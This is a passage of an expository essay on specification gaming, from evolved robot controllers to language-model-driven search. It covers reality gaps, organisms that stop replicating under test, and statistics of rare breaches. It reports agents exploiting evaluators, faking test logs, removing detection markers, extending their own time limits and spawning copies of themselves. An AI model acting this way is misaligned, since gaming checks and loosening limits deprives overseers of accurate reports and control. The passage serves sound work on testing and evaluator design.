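Jakobi's answer was to separate the features that matter to the task from those that do not, and to adjust the noise for each group. Controllers then learn to ignore the irrelevant features and to cope with variation in the important ones. For example, if the colour of the floor changes at random from one trial to the next, a controller that navigates by colour scores badly. However, the designer has to decide which features are irrelevant, and controllers can still evolve to exploit a feature that stays fixed because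 nobody thought about it.

*Domain randomisation* applies the same idea to the simulator's settings. Each trial uses different values for quantities such as friction and weight, so a controller has to work across the whole range. This helps when the designer knows which quantities are uncertain, but it cannot add a process that the simulator leaves out. For example, varying the aircraft's weight in Feldt's experiment would not have made the tape stretch.

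The way the evaluator combines the trials also matters, because an exploit that usually fails can still have the highest average score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues began each Q\*bert game with a random delay, so the starting conditions varied. When they tested the record-breaking network on 30 games, it failed to trigger the bug in 22 of them. Its average score was still about 263,000, compared with about 17,000 for the next-best run, because its scores in the other eight games were so large.

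To enforce a limit, the designer can reject any candidate with a breach recorded in even one trial, however good its average. Suppose a controller breaks the limit in 30% of the simulator's settings, and the simulator records the breach correctly. The controller's chance of getting through 20 random trials unnoticed is 0.7<sup>20</sup>, or about 1 in 1,250. If the simulator can't record the breach in any setting, the chance is 100% however many trials there are.

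Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux brought the real robot into the search with their *transferability approach*, published in 2013. The algorithm occasionally tries a candidate on the robot and measures how far its behaviour differs from the simulation. It uses these trials to build a model that predicts the difference for other candidates. It then selects for a high score in simulation and a small predicted difference as separate objectives, which steers the search away from behaviour that the simulator reproduces poorly.

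This method directly addresses the cause of the problem and needs far fewer real trials than evolving on the robot from the start. But its predictions come from few trials and can be wrong, and selection can exploit prediction errors just as it exploits simulator errors. A few trials are also unlikely to include a rare breach, and somebody has to make sure the trials themselves are safe.

Grefenstette and Connie Ramsey tried to improve the simulator itself. In their system, a simulator runs continuously on the robot and adjusts its settings to match what the robot encounters. Evolution continues in this updated simulator, and the robot adopts new rules that are likely to improve its performance. This can correct for a worn motor or a drifting sensor, but the robot has to encounter a mismatch before the system can correct it, which may be too late to prevent a serious breach.

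### How large the gap is now

Training in simulation can now produce excellent robots despite the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues describe four-legged robots that cross difficult terrain, arms that assemble parts, and small drones that have beaten human champions in races. Modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, which allows much more varied training than was possible in the early evolutionary experiments. Most of these controllers learned from rewards rather than evolving, but they faced the same gap between simulation and reality.

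Aljalbout and colleagues think a simulator can't copy the real world exactly and doesn't need to, since a controller can transfer successfully if it is robust to the differences. They also describe the gap between simulation and reality as many smaller gaps, so no single number could express its size. Physical contact, materials that bend, and wear are still hard to simulate. Simulators rarely model batteries, although a motor's maximum torque falls with the battery's voltage. They usually represent people as simple figures with preset movements, and a controller can exploit wrong assumptions about how people behave. For example, a robot might pass every simulated safety test by driving straight at people if the simulated people always step aside.

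The successes mainly show that the performance gap can be small, and performance is a poor guide to whether a limit holds. Suppose a robot has to stop before a line. In simulation, it brakes at full power over 1 metre and stops 5 centimetres short. If a weak battery reduces its braking force by 10%, it needs 1.11 metres and stops 6 centimetres past the line. Its journey takes almost the same time, so a score based on speed would hardly change.

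Demonstrations can also make the gap between simulation and reality look smaller than it would be in daily use. Lehman observed in 2019 that researchers in evolutionary robotics often arrange the real test area to resemble the bare simulated one. Many of these transfers to real robots are single, closely supervised experiments, and nobody keeps using the robot afterwards.

### From a simulated pass to a real machine

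A simulated pass can be good evidence about the machine if the designer knows how wrong the simulator might be. Let *g* again be the amount by which a controller exceeds a limit, and let *ε* be the most by which the simulator could understate it. The real machine is certain to stay within the limit only if

*g in simulation + ε ≤ 0*

Suppose the real deceleration could be up to 5% higher than in Feldt's simulator. A program with a simulated peak of 2.7g would pass the test, but its real peak could be as high as 2.835g, above the 2.8g limit. To be safe, the designer would have to reject any program with a simulated peak above about 2.66g. The rule has to include this margin because the best-scoring designs often lie at the edge of what a rule allows.

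*ε* has to be measured on the real machine. The measurements should include the evolved controller, not just an ordinary one, because selection favours controllers that perform better in the simulator than in reality. Even then, *ε* applies only to conditions like those in which it was measured.

For some limits, no safety margin is large enough. When the force in Feldt's simulator overflowed, the recorded value had no relation to the real one. A run with no recorded violations is also no evidence that the system won't harm people or objects the simulator leaves out.

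## Why might the designer not notice, and how much can testing show?

Even with an accurate simulator and a correctly encoded rule, the designer sees how a controller behaves only in the situations tested. If it follows the rule in those situations but breaks it in others, the tests show no violations. Evolution can produce such a controller because selection rewards behaving differently under test, or because a rare violation happens not to occur during testing.

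### Organisms that stopped reproducing under test

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University ran into this problem while studying digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster, and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study their ability to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to keep them from getting any faster.

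Lehman, Ofria and colleagues describe how Ofria enforced this limit. After every mutation, the system paused to measure how fast the mutant replicated in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady at first but later began to rise.

Ofria found that the test environment supplied the same inputs every time. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they appeared not to replicate. In the main population, where the inputs varied, they copied themselves faster than before.

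He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but the rates still rose, because organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and could then benefit from the task in the main population.

A little algebra shows why randomness pays. Let *r* be the share of occasions on which an organism performs the task, and suppose that its advantage in the main population is proportional to *r*. If it has to get through *k* separate tests without performing the task, its expected advantage is proportional to

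*r(1 − r)<sup>k</sup>*

The expected advantage is greatest when *r* = 1/(*k* + 1). With one test, the best rate is 50%, and with 99 tests it is 1%. The extra tests cut the expected advantage by a factor of nearly 70, but the best rate is never zero.

Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that would otherwise have replicated faster than its ancestors. The check now applied to the live population, so organisms no longer benefited from passing a separate test. This remedy suits a population of programs, where catching a breach late does no harm, but an armed drone's first breach in service may be shooting down a friendly aircraft.

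### Passing a test of learning without learning

The neural networks that exploited the alternation of food and poison, instead of learning which was which, also depended on a feature of their test. After a reward they refused the next object, and after a punishment they ate it. If the objects came in random order, this rule would do no better than chance.

The regular order could have spoiled the research as well as the networks. In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) investigate catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. A network that follows the alternating rule has learned nothing about the objects, so it has nothing to forget, but anyone judging it by its score alone would conclude that it had learned very well and forgotten nothing.

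Neither result required any intent to deceive, although Lehman and colleagues describe Ofria's organisms as in effect "playing dead". One mutation might speed up an organism, and another might make it halt on a particular input. The system deletes an organism that has only the first, and the second brings no advantage by itself. An organism with both passes the test and outbreeds its neighbours, so its descendants fill the population. The alternating networks spread in the same way, because they scored well and needed very few connections to do so.

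### What the designer can see by looking

Ofria noticed the problem because he also measured replication in the main population. Ellefsen and colleagues looked inside their networks and found almost no connections. Feldt became suspicious of the aircraft brake because it scored too well too soon. Each of them had some evidence besides the score and knew enough about the task to find it odd. Such signs are easy to miss, and researchers using language models to guide evolution have published faulty results before outsiders caught the error.

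Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly, and to look for exploits as an adversary would. Watching works well for behaviour that happens every time. Sims's towers fell over in every trial, so one replay was enough. But if a controller breaks a rule in 1% of scenarios, a designer who watches 20 random replays has an 18% chance of seeing a breach. A 95% chance requires 299 replays, and the designer still has to recognise the breach when it appears.

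### How a rare breach survives selection

A computer can process far more trials than a person can, so the designer can leave the checking to the evaluator. In the missile battery example, suppose some controllers fire as soon as an aircraft's radio reply is overdue, while others send a second query first. The shortcut saves a few seconds in every raid. But in one raid out of 100, on average, a friendly aircraft's first reply gets lost and a battery using the shortcut shoots it down.

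The evaluator gives each controller 100 random raids and rejects any that causes the loss of a friendly aircraft. A controller that takes the shortcut passes with probability

*0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37*

If a run produces 10,000 controllers and 100 of them take the shortcut, while the rest are safe, about 37 of the 100 will pass. Those 37 make up less than 0.4% of the controllers that pass, so a designer who picked a passing controller at random would almost certainly get a safe one. But a genetic algorithm picks the highest scorer. If the time saved by the shortcut adds more to the score than the other differences between controllers, the winner will be one of the 37.

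This calculation assumes that each candidate faces its own random raids. If they all face the same 100 raids, the controllers with the shortcut pass or fail together. The set has a 37% chance of containing no raid with a lost reply, and if the designer uses such a set for the whole run, selection never acts against the shortcut. Drawing new raids for every generation is safer, because the shortcut then loses 63% of its copies each time and can spread only if each copy leaves about 2.7 times as many offspring as a safe controller.

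With 1,000 raids per candidate, a controller that takes the shortcut has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing. The table shows how many controllers out of 100 would pass at different breach rates.

| Breaches the rule in | Pass 100 tests | Pass 1,000 tests | Pass 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 scenario in 10 | 0.003 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 scenario in 100 | 37 | 0.004 | almost 0 |
| 1 scenario in 1,000 | 90 | 37 | 0.005 |
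| 1 scenario in 10,000 | 99 | 90 | 37 |

Running ten times as many tests removes the controllers that fail once in 100 raids, but those that fail once in 1,000 then pass as often as the first group did before. The extra tests still improve safety, most of all when a rarer breach also brings a smaller advantage, as it does for Ofria's organisms. They help less when a shortcut saves time in every raid, because it keeps its full advantage however rarely it causes a failure.

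### Keeping some tests out of selection

The winner's clean record on the selection tests is weak evidence, because no candidate could win without one. High scores are also weak evidence when luck affects them. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) discusses searches that keep the best candidate found for each kind of behaviour, when a candidate's score can vary between trials. If the search tests each candidate only once, it tends to keep those that had a lucky trial. According to the paper, the final collection then consists mostly of candidates that are worse than they appear.

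Testing the collection again shows how much of its apparent quality was luck. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the collection as the search presents it "illusory" and contrasts it with a "corrected" version. Similarly, a designer can run the winning missile controller on 1,000 raids that played no part in evolution. If the controller takes the shortcut, it will almost certainly fail.

When a candidate fails its tests, the designer will naturally choose another or repeat the run, then test again. This makes the tests a further round of selection, so they are no longer an independent check. Suppose that every finalist breaks the rule in one raid out of 1,000. Each has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 new raids, so the chance that at least one of five finalists passes is 90%.

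Using the same 1,000 raids for every finalist also makes later controllers fit those raids in particular, because the designer sees which ones cause trouble and changes the fitness function to deal with them. Any test that influences the next version has become part of training, so that version needs new tests. Lehman observes that some evolutionary robotics experiments have no separate tests and judge a controller only in the situations in which it evolved. That may be enough to show that a search method works, but it is little evidence of how the robot would behave anywhere else.

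### What a clean record shows about the final controller

Suppose the designer does everything properly, fixes on one controller and runs it through *n* new, independent tests without a breach. If its true rate of breach is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n*

If a controller passes *n* tests without a breach, statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound on its breach rate, because a controller with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The bound is 3% after 100 clean tests and 0.3% after 1,000. Getting it down to one in a million takes about three million clean tests.

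A designer who has tried several finalists needs more clean tests of each one. With ten finalists, a simple correction is to allow each a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly instead of 5%. This raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 5.3/*n*, so the controller that the designer approves needs about 5.3 million clean tests.

Three million ten-minute raids would take 57 years in real time. A thousand computers simulating them at normal speed would finish in three weeks, but the bound would then apply to the simulator. It would apply to the real battery only to the extent that the simulated raids match real ones.

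The tests also have to be a fair sample of the situations that the battery will meet. The controller described earlier spares whatever comes from the south. If bad weather sends a friendly aircraft in from the north in one real raid out of 1,000, the controller's true breach rate is one in 1,000. A set of 3,000 test raids drawn from real conditions would have a 95% chance of exposing the fault. But if every friendly aircraft in the tests came from the south, the controller would pass all three million, and the bound of one in a million would be too low by a factor of 1,000.

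In war, the sample may also go out of date because an enemy who learns what confuses the battery can deliberately make that rare situation common.

### Software that lives depend on

For some systems, even one failure in a million is far too many. Butler and Finelli calculate how much testing the controls of an aircraft or a nuclear reactor would need in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. The limit for such systems has traditionally been between one failure in ten million missions and one in a billion, with each mission lasting one to ten hours.

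If a system fails in one ten-hour mission out of a billion, it runs for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. Testing a single copy, we would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure. The wait would be 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

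Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli use data from an earlier experiment in which researchers repeatedly tested a program and removed each fault they found. After the first repair, the program failed on 98% of inputs. After the third it failed on 0.26%, and after the sixth on 0.08%. If this trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the standard of one failure in a billion missions. At ten inputs a second, finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

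The same pattern limits how much designers can gain by patching a fitness function after each exploit. The frequent exploits turn up first, so early patches bring large improvements. The remaining exploits are rarer and take longer to find.

Another idea is to use several programs and let them vote. If three controllers each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can assume independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Measuring how often extremely reliable versions fail together takes as long as testing the whole system.

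Voting among evolved controllers has an additional weakness, because the controllers usually share an evaluator. Three batteries that evolved in raids where friendly aircraft always came from the south might all learn to spare only aircraft from that direction. All three would then vote to fire on a friendly aircraft from the north.

These results rule out testing as a way to establish extreme reliability, but testing can still do a good deal. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that a computer can test quickly. By their calculation, a system that receives one input a day, each of which can be tested in a tenth of a second, would need 1.3 years of testing instead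 of 1.1 million. They add that this figure is optimistic because the software of slow systems usually takes longer to run.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that we can scientifically justify claiming only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. A modest level is not enough for a weapon that must never fire at its own side. It is enough for a warehouse robot that is allowed to scrape a shelf once in 1,000 trips, and 3,000 trips without a scrape would support the claim that the robot stays within that limit.

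### Using search to find breaches

Testers can search for rare breaches instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. This method, called search-based testing, uses the same kind of search that finds loopholes in a rule. The controller stays fixed, and each candidate is a test scenario. A scenario scores well if it brings the controller close to a breach, so selection produces harder and harder tests.

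Suppose the battery hits a friendly aircraft only if the aircraft comes from the north, has a weak radio and is flying close to an enemy. If each condition holds in one random raid in 100, independently of the others, all three hold in one raid in a million, so random testing would need a million raids, on average, to find the breach. But if each condition brings the missile a little nearer to the friendly aircraft, a search that rewards near misses can find the conditions one at a time, in about 100 raids each, or about 300 in total.

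A search of this kind tends to return many versions of the same breach. One remedy is *novelty search*, which Lehman devised with Kenneth Stanley. It selects candidates that differ from earlier ones, whatever their score. Lehman reports that Goldsby and Cheng (2010) used it with genetic programming to probe the designs of a robot's navigation system and a car's door locks. Their program evolved logical statements that were true of each design, including some that nobody had asked for, and revealed unwanted behaviour in both.

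*Quality-diversity* methods look for candidates that are both different and high-scoring. One of them is MAP-Elites, which produced the robot that walked on its elbows. Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025), in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, used a later method related to MAP-Elites to find ground that simulated walking robots could not cross. Sixty-four numbers described the bumps and hollows in each terrain. A terrain scored well if it caused a lot of stumbling, hard footfalls and wandering off course, and the search kept the highest-scoring terrain for each mixture of these faults.

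For Cassie, a two-legged robot, the search produced 930 terrains from about four million simulated crossings, which took eight hours on two graphics processors. One terrain showed that the robot always veered to one side on a narrow platform, but only when the platform was a particular width. Engineers testing a few hand-made platforms could easily have missed this.

More recently, *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. It tested three such models on ten simulated tasks that involved picking up an object and putting it down. The search varied 25 numbers, including the positions of the objects, the camera and the lamp, and was limited to 3,200 trials for each model, with four trials in each setting. If a change altered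 the meaning of an instruction such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate", a repair step moved the objects back into a suitable arrangement.

In both studies, controllers that did very well on ordinary tests often failed in the scenarios the search found. The researchers then trained the controllers on some of those scenarios and tested them on others.

| Controller | Success on ordinary tests | Success on scenarios found by search | The same, after training on such scenarios |
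|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie (two legs) | 99.7% | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| ANYmal (four legs) | 97.1% | 59.8% | 91.4% |
| π0-FAST (robot arm) | 96.8% | 54.8% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (robot arm) | 96.2% | 47.2% | 69.1% |
| π0.5 (robot arm) | 98.4% | 38.0% | 81.8% |

These controllers were not evolved, but a tester could examine an evolved one in the same way. The search selected scenarios for their difficulty, so the low percentages do not estimate how the robots would perform in use. Not all the failures breached a safety limit. A walking robot failed if its body hit something, usually the ground, but a robot arm failed if it did not complete its task.

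Search was most useful for finding failures in the best model, π0.5. Zhao and colleagues also changed the usual settings at random and kept the resulting settings in which a model sometimes failed. The weakest of the three models, π0-FAST, succeeded in only 29% of trials in these random settings, so its faults could be found without search. π0.5 succeeded in 77% of trials in the random settings, but in only 38% in the settings found by search. This is encouraging for safety testing, because the failures that matter there are the ones random tests seldom find.

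### When the search finds nothing

A single genuine breach proves that a controller is unsafe, but a search that finds none is much harder to interpret, even after millions of trials. The 3/*n* bound does not apply, because it requires a random sample of real conditions and the search targets particular scenarios.

The search can only test conditions that its scenarios can describe. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues varied the shape of the ground but not its friction or stiffness, so their method could not discover that a robot slips on ice. The search also needs an evaluator that detects breaches. If the evaluator failed to record the loss of a friendly aircraft, a scenario that caused such a loss would score nothing for it and die out.

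Some breaches also give no warning. The search for the battery's weakness took only 300 raids because each condition met produced a nearer miss. If the missile stayed well clear until all three conditions held, every other raid would score the same, and the search would be back to one chance in a million. Ofria's first evasive organisms would be just as hard to expose in a test environment that always used the same inputs, no matter how many other features the tester varied.

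A search for breaches can also exploit flaws in its own scoring. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues warn that some of their terrains may be impossible for the robot to cross, and that others are unrealistic. Zhao and colleagues guarded against impossible tasks by giving a score of zero to any setting in which all four trials failed. This suited their purpose because they wanted successful attempts to use in training. The same scoring would be a mistake in a safety test, because it would discard the settings in which a controller breaks the rule every time.

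The tester has to run a new search against each retrained controller, because it may have new faults. All three robot arms, for example, became somewhat worse at the ordinary tasks after retraining, and π0-FAST fell from 96.8% to 89.6%. The improved figures in the table come from scenarios that the researchers found by attacking the original controllers, so they may not reveal new faults.

Testing is proof only when it covers every case, as it did when Hodjat's team ran an evolved program on every possible input. Most controllers have too many possible inputs for this. For a controller with 12 sensor readings, each with ten possible values, there are a trillion combinations. A computer that checked a million of them a second would finish in under 12 days. If the controller's action also depended on the previous set of readings, the same computer would need about 30 billion years.

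## What changes when a language model writes the mutations?

In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, a language model writes the changes that an ordinary genetic algorithm makes at random. The evaluator still determines which programs survive, so any gap between the encoded rule and the intended one remains. But a language model can also use what it learned about software in training to write programs that exploit the code that scores them.

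### The AlphaEvolve loop

To start a run of AlphaEvolve, the user supplies a description of the problem, a simple program to improve and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, set out the loop that AlphaEvolve shares with its open-source imitators:

1. Choose a parent program from a database, using the scores.
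2. Put the parent's code, the problem description and some instructions into a prompt.
3. Have a language model write a change to the code.
4. Run the new program and score it with the evaluator.
5. Store the program and its score in the database, and return to step 1.

The database usually holds several separate populations, called islands, which occasionally exchange their best programs. The separation keeps one early success from taking over the whole search.

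The method has produced mathematical discoveries. FunSearch, an earlier system from Google DeepMind, worked on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three in a line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection of anecdotes about digital evolution, reports that FunSearch led to the largest improvement in the lower bound in 20 years. AlphaEvolve later improved methods of matrix multiplication that had stood for more than 50 years.

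### Why informed mutations find different loopholes

Random mutation finds a loophole if one change is enough, or if every step on the way scores well. A language model can write many coordinated lines at once, so it can reach programs whose half-finished versions would all fail. This helps it find good designs as well as loopholes.

A case from AlphaEvolve shows the difference. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, but one user found that a program had created a new type of list and redefined its length. Python, the language AlphaEvolve's programs use, lets a program define its own type of list and set the number returned when other code checks its length. Suppose an evaluator awards one point for each item in a list. A program could return a five-item list whose length is defined as a million, and the unchanged evaluator would award it a million points.

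Defining such a list takes about 40 characters. A mutation that inserted 40 random characters from the 95 or so on a keyboard would have less than a 1 in 10<sup>79</sup> chance of getting them all right. Genetic programming has better odds because it recombines working operations, but it could produce this exploit only if the designer had included an operation for defining new types. A language model can write the definition without one, because it is a routine piece of code.

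Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that systems that judge a model's code by running it seem particularly prone to such exploits. Some FunSearch programs altered their own inputs or the evaluator's shared variables. Others returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, or lists of identical vectors that the scoring code mishandled. In one case, the search found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match.

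GenProg's random edits had also damaged an evaluator by deleting its files of correct answers. In the FunSearch case, a program had to find the answer in memory and overwrite it with something useful, which is much harder to do by accident.

### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, gives the broadest account of such exploits in ordinary use. Bäuerle and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve to 11 university mathematicians for three months. The mathematicians chose their own problems in combinatorics, geometry and probability, and set up more than 2,300 experiments. The researchers interviewed them, read their messages to the development team and logged their experiments.

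Specification gaming was a frequent cause of failure. One mathematician said that when a run seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating". Another said that closing the loopholes took a lot of effort. Bäuerle and colleagues do not count the affected runs, so their study gives no rate.

Before each run, the mathematicians used a language model as a critic to check the experiment's design for patterns that had led to exploits. It caught many common faults, but new exploits still appeared once evolution began. The critic examined the set-up and not the thousands of programs that followed, so it could warn only about loopholes that somebody had already seen or that were visible in advance.

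Reading the programs is rarely practical. A run can last for days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. The mathematicians mostly looked at the score chart and pictures of the mathematical objects the programs built. When they found an exploit, they changed the evaluation function and started again. They also published several papers on their discoveries, so the exploits slowed the work but didn't make the tool useless.

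### Do more capable models exploit the evaluator more often?

Ishibashi and colleagues at the Japanese company NEC measured how often exploits occurred. Their system, Vesper, replaces the single reply in step 3 with a coding agent. This agent is a language model that can open files, run programs and correct its errors before it submits a candidate. It works in a folder that also contains the evaluation code.

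The task was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 without overlaps and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best human result is 2.634. Each run could use 40 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A second agent inspected each candidate's code and did not let the candidate become a parent if it judged that the code exploited the evaluator. In some runs, the main agents could also consult a database of everything tried so far. The table gives averages over two runs.

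| Model writing the programs | Could consult past attempts | Programs per run | Flagged as exploits | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (stronger) | yes | 568 | 92 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (stronger) | no | 338 | 26 | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini (weaker) | yes | 87 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini (weaker) | no | 101 | 0 | 0% |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit the evaluator more often. The difference is large, but it comes from two models on one task, and nobody measured the accuracy of the agent that detected the exploits.

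The runs without detection provide a check that does not depend on that agent. The circles cannot cover more area than the square, so π times the sum of the squared radii is at most 1. The square of the sum of 26 numbers is at most 26 times the sum of their squares. Together these give

*sum of radii ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88*

The stronger model's runs produced scores above ten billion, which plainly came from exploits. The weaker model's highest scores, 2.63598 and 2.63586, were both possible, so it produced no obvious exploits, though it may have used subtler ones.

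Access to the evaluator may matter as much as ability. Ishibashi and colleagues also ran the stronger model in OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, where it writes each change in a single reply and cannot open files or run tests. None of the roughly 1,500 programs it wrote there got an impossible score, and the highest was 2.541, whereas the same model did produce impossible scores as an agent. The two systems also differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence.

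Dharna and colleagues describe a case that fits the claim about capability, although it involves learning from rewards rather than evolution. A program playing the dungeon game NetHack had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Earlier methods often failed, but a new one that used a language model's judgement of what looks like progress succeeded in 40% of games. The program did this by staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters look like other characters until one looked like the Oracle. Earlier methods had not found this loophole, although it was already in the task.

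Detection had a limited effect on Vesper's results. Ishibashi and colleagues report that it improved the stronger model's search. But after they discarded every score above 3 from the runs without detection, the best remaining score was 2.63599, the same as the best with detection. The search may have found excellent packings despite exploits in the population because the separate islands limited their spread. Detection also uses tokens, so runs with detection tried fewer programs.

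In circle packing, a simple upper bound on the score is enough to expose the crudest exploits. But counting breaches of a safety limit can't expose a controller that has disabled the check, because its record would show zero breaches, just as a perfect controller's would.

### Published results that were partly false

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics processors. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested it on 250 operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. For each operation, a language model first wrote a kernel whose output matched PyTorch's. The system then evolved the kernel to run faster, with several models proposing changes and the evaluator checking that the output was still correct.

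Lange and colleagues reported that 186 of the kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch's own, with a median speedup of 1.52 times, and that a few were more than 50 times faster. They also released more than 17,000 "verified" kernels.

Outsiders could not reproduce some of the speedups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user found that some of the kernels exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which in some cases let them avoid the correctness check. Sakana admitted the problem within four days of the paper's date, in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). Sakana said that combining evolution with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

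"Verified" therefore meant only that a kernel had passed a check that some kernels could avoid. The episode also shows that competent designers can miss an exploit and publish it. The correction came quickly because Sakana had released the kernels for anyone to run.

*Evolution or Illusion*, by Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research (2026), raises a wider doubt about published results. Researchers usually compare search methods on one to three runs. Oved and colleagues tested three methods on five common tasks, with 40 independent runs of 200 steps for each method, and found that the ranking often depends on the number of runs. On one task, the method that was worst with a single run was best with 40.

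They did not retest published discoveries, so we can't tell from their results how many of those would survive better evaluation. But the evaluator for one of their five tasks had a serious fault. The task was to order 100 database transactions to finish as quickly as possible, and the score was a million divided by one more than the total time. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all of them appeared. The table gives the best program from each method, tested on three sets of 100 transactions.

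| Search method | Score | Transactions scheduled, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 255 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 |

The ranking on this task is the reverse of what a user would want. The top-ranked program schedules one transaction from each set and skips the other 99, much as GenProg's "sorting" program returned an empty list.

Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced this extreme exploit. A researcher who did one run would have had a 5% chance of seeing it, and three runs would have raised that to 15%. More search therefore makes an exploit more likely to appear, but also gives the designer more chances to discover the fault. Oved and colleagues noticed it and left the programs in their results to keep the scores comparable with earlier work.

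Evolution may also contribute less to the results than it appears to. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reanalyses existing runs and finds that asking a model for many independent solutions can often match evolutionary search with far fewer tokens. This simpler method keeps the same loopholes, because picking the best solution still selects for whatever the evaluator rewards.

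### Explicit limits in code that the system can edit

Most of these exploits inflated a score. Two cases involve a limit that somebody had stated outright.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, evolves coding agents that rewrite their own code. It picks an agent from its archive, has it modify itself and tests the result on programming tasks. Over one run, the share of tasks solved on a well-known benchmark rose from 20% to 50%.

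However, Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that some agents wrote false logs that looked like the output of a successful test, without ever running the test. They later treated these logs as real and concluded that their changes worked.

The researchers tried to use evolution to remove this fault. They wrote a scoring function that used special markers to detect false reports of tool use, and told the system not to remove the markers. Many of the resulting agents made fewer false reports. But in some cases the system removed the markers, and one agent produced this way got a perfect score because the function could no longer detect false reports.

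The ban on removing markers was only in the instructions. The score did not enforce it, and the agents could change the code that contained the markers. The researchers caught the exploit because the archive records every change from parent to child. Sakana AI acknowledges that it was easy to catch in this case because the change was obvious to anyone who looked.

The other case comes from the AI Scientist, which uses language models to propose, run and write up machine-learning experiments. Its developers gave each experiment two hours. When one reached the limit, the system edited the script to allow four hours instead of making its code faster. Another experiment kept launching copies of itself until it crashed. The AI Scientist is not mainly an evolutionary search, but it shows how easily a language model can write an edit that loosens a limit. A model can read the error message and look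 for the setting that caused it, whereas random mutation would have to change the right number in the right line by chance.

### How well the defences work

The most direct defence is to keep the scoring code out of the candidate's reach. Making it read-only is not enough, as the redefined list shows, because the evaluator also runs code that arrives with the candidate's answer. It is safer to run the candidate in a sealed-off process, accept only plain numbers and text in a fixed format, and calculate the score in a separate process. A list in plain text cannot carry its own definition of length, and a program cannot alter an answer stored on another machine. Isolation does not fix a missing rule, however, because a schedule with three transactions is still valid plain text.

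Designers can also limit how much of a program the model may change at once. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of this kind of search in computer systems research, reports that letting the model rewrite whole files made exploits significantly more frequent and more subtle than restricting it to small edits. It also advises users to remove any code that does not need to evolve. But a model restricted to small edits explores less, so this defence gives up some of the advantage of using a language model.

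Testing the winner on fresh cases exposes a program that has memorised the old ones, but it did not expose the AdaEvolve scheduler. Although that task generates new transactions for each evaluation and Oved and colleagues retested the best programs, the same incomplete check passed them each time. A final test needs both different data and different checking code, preferably written by somebody who has not seen the original evaluator.

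A second language model can review each candidate, as in Vesper. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting such exploits, found that this works very well on clear-cut programming-contest problems. One model, GPT-5, wrongly flagged one program and missed no known exploits. *EvilGenie* says that larger programs with more complex goals are probably much harder to judge, and cites other researchers who had less success.

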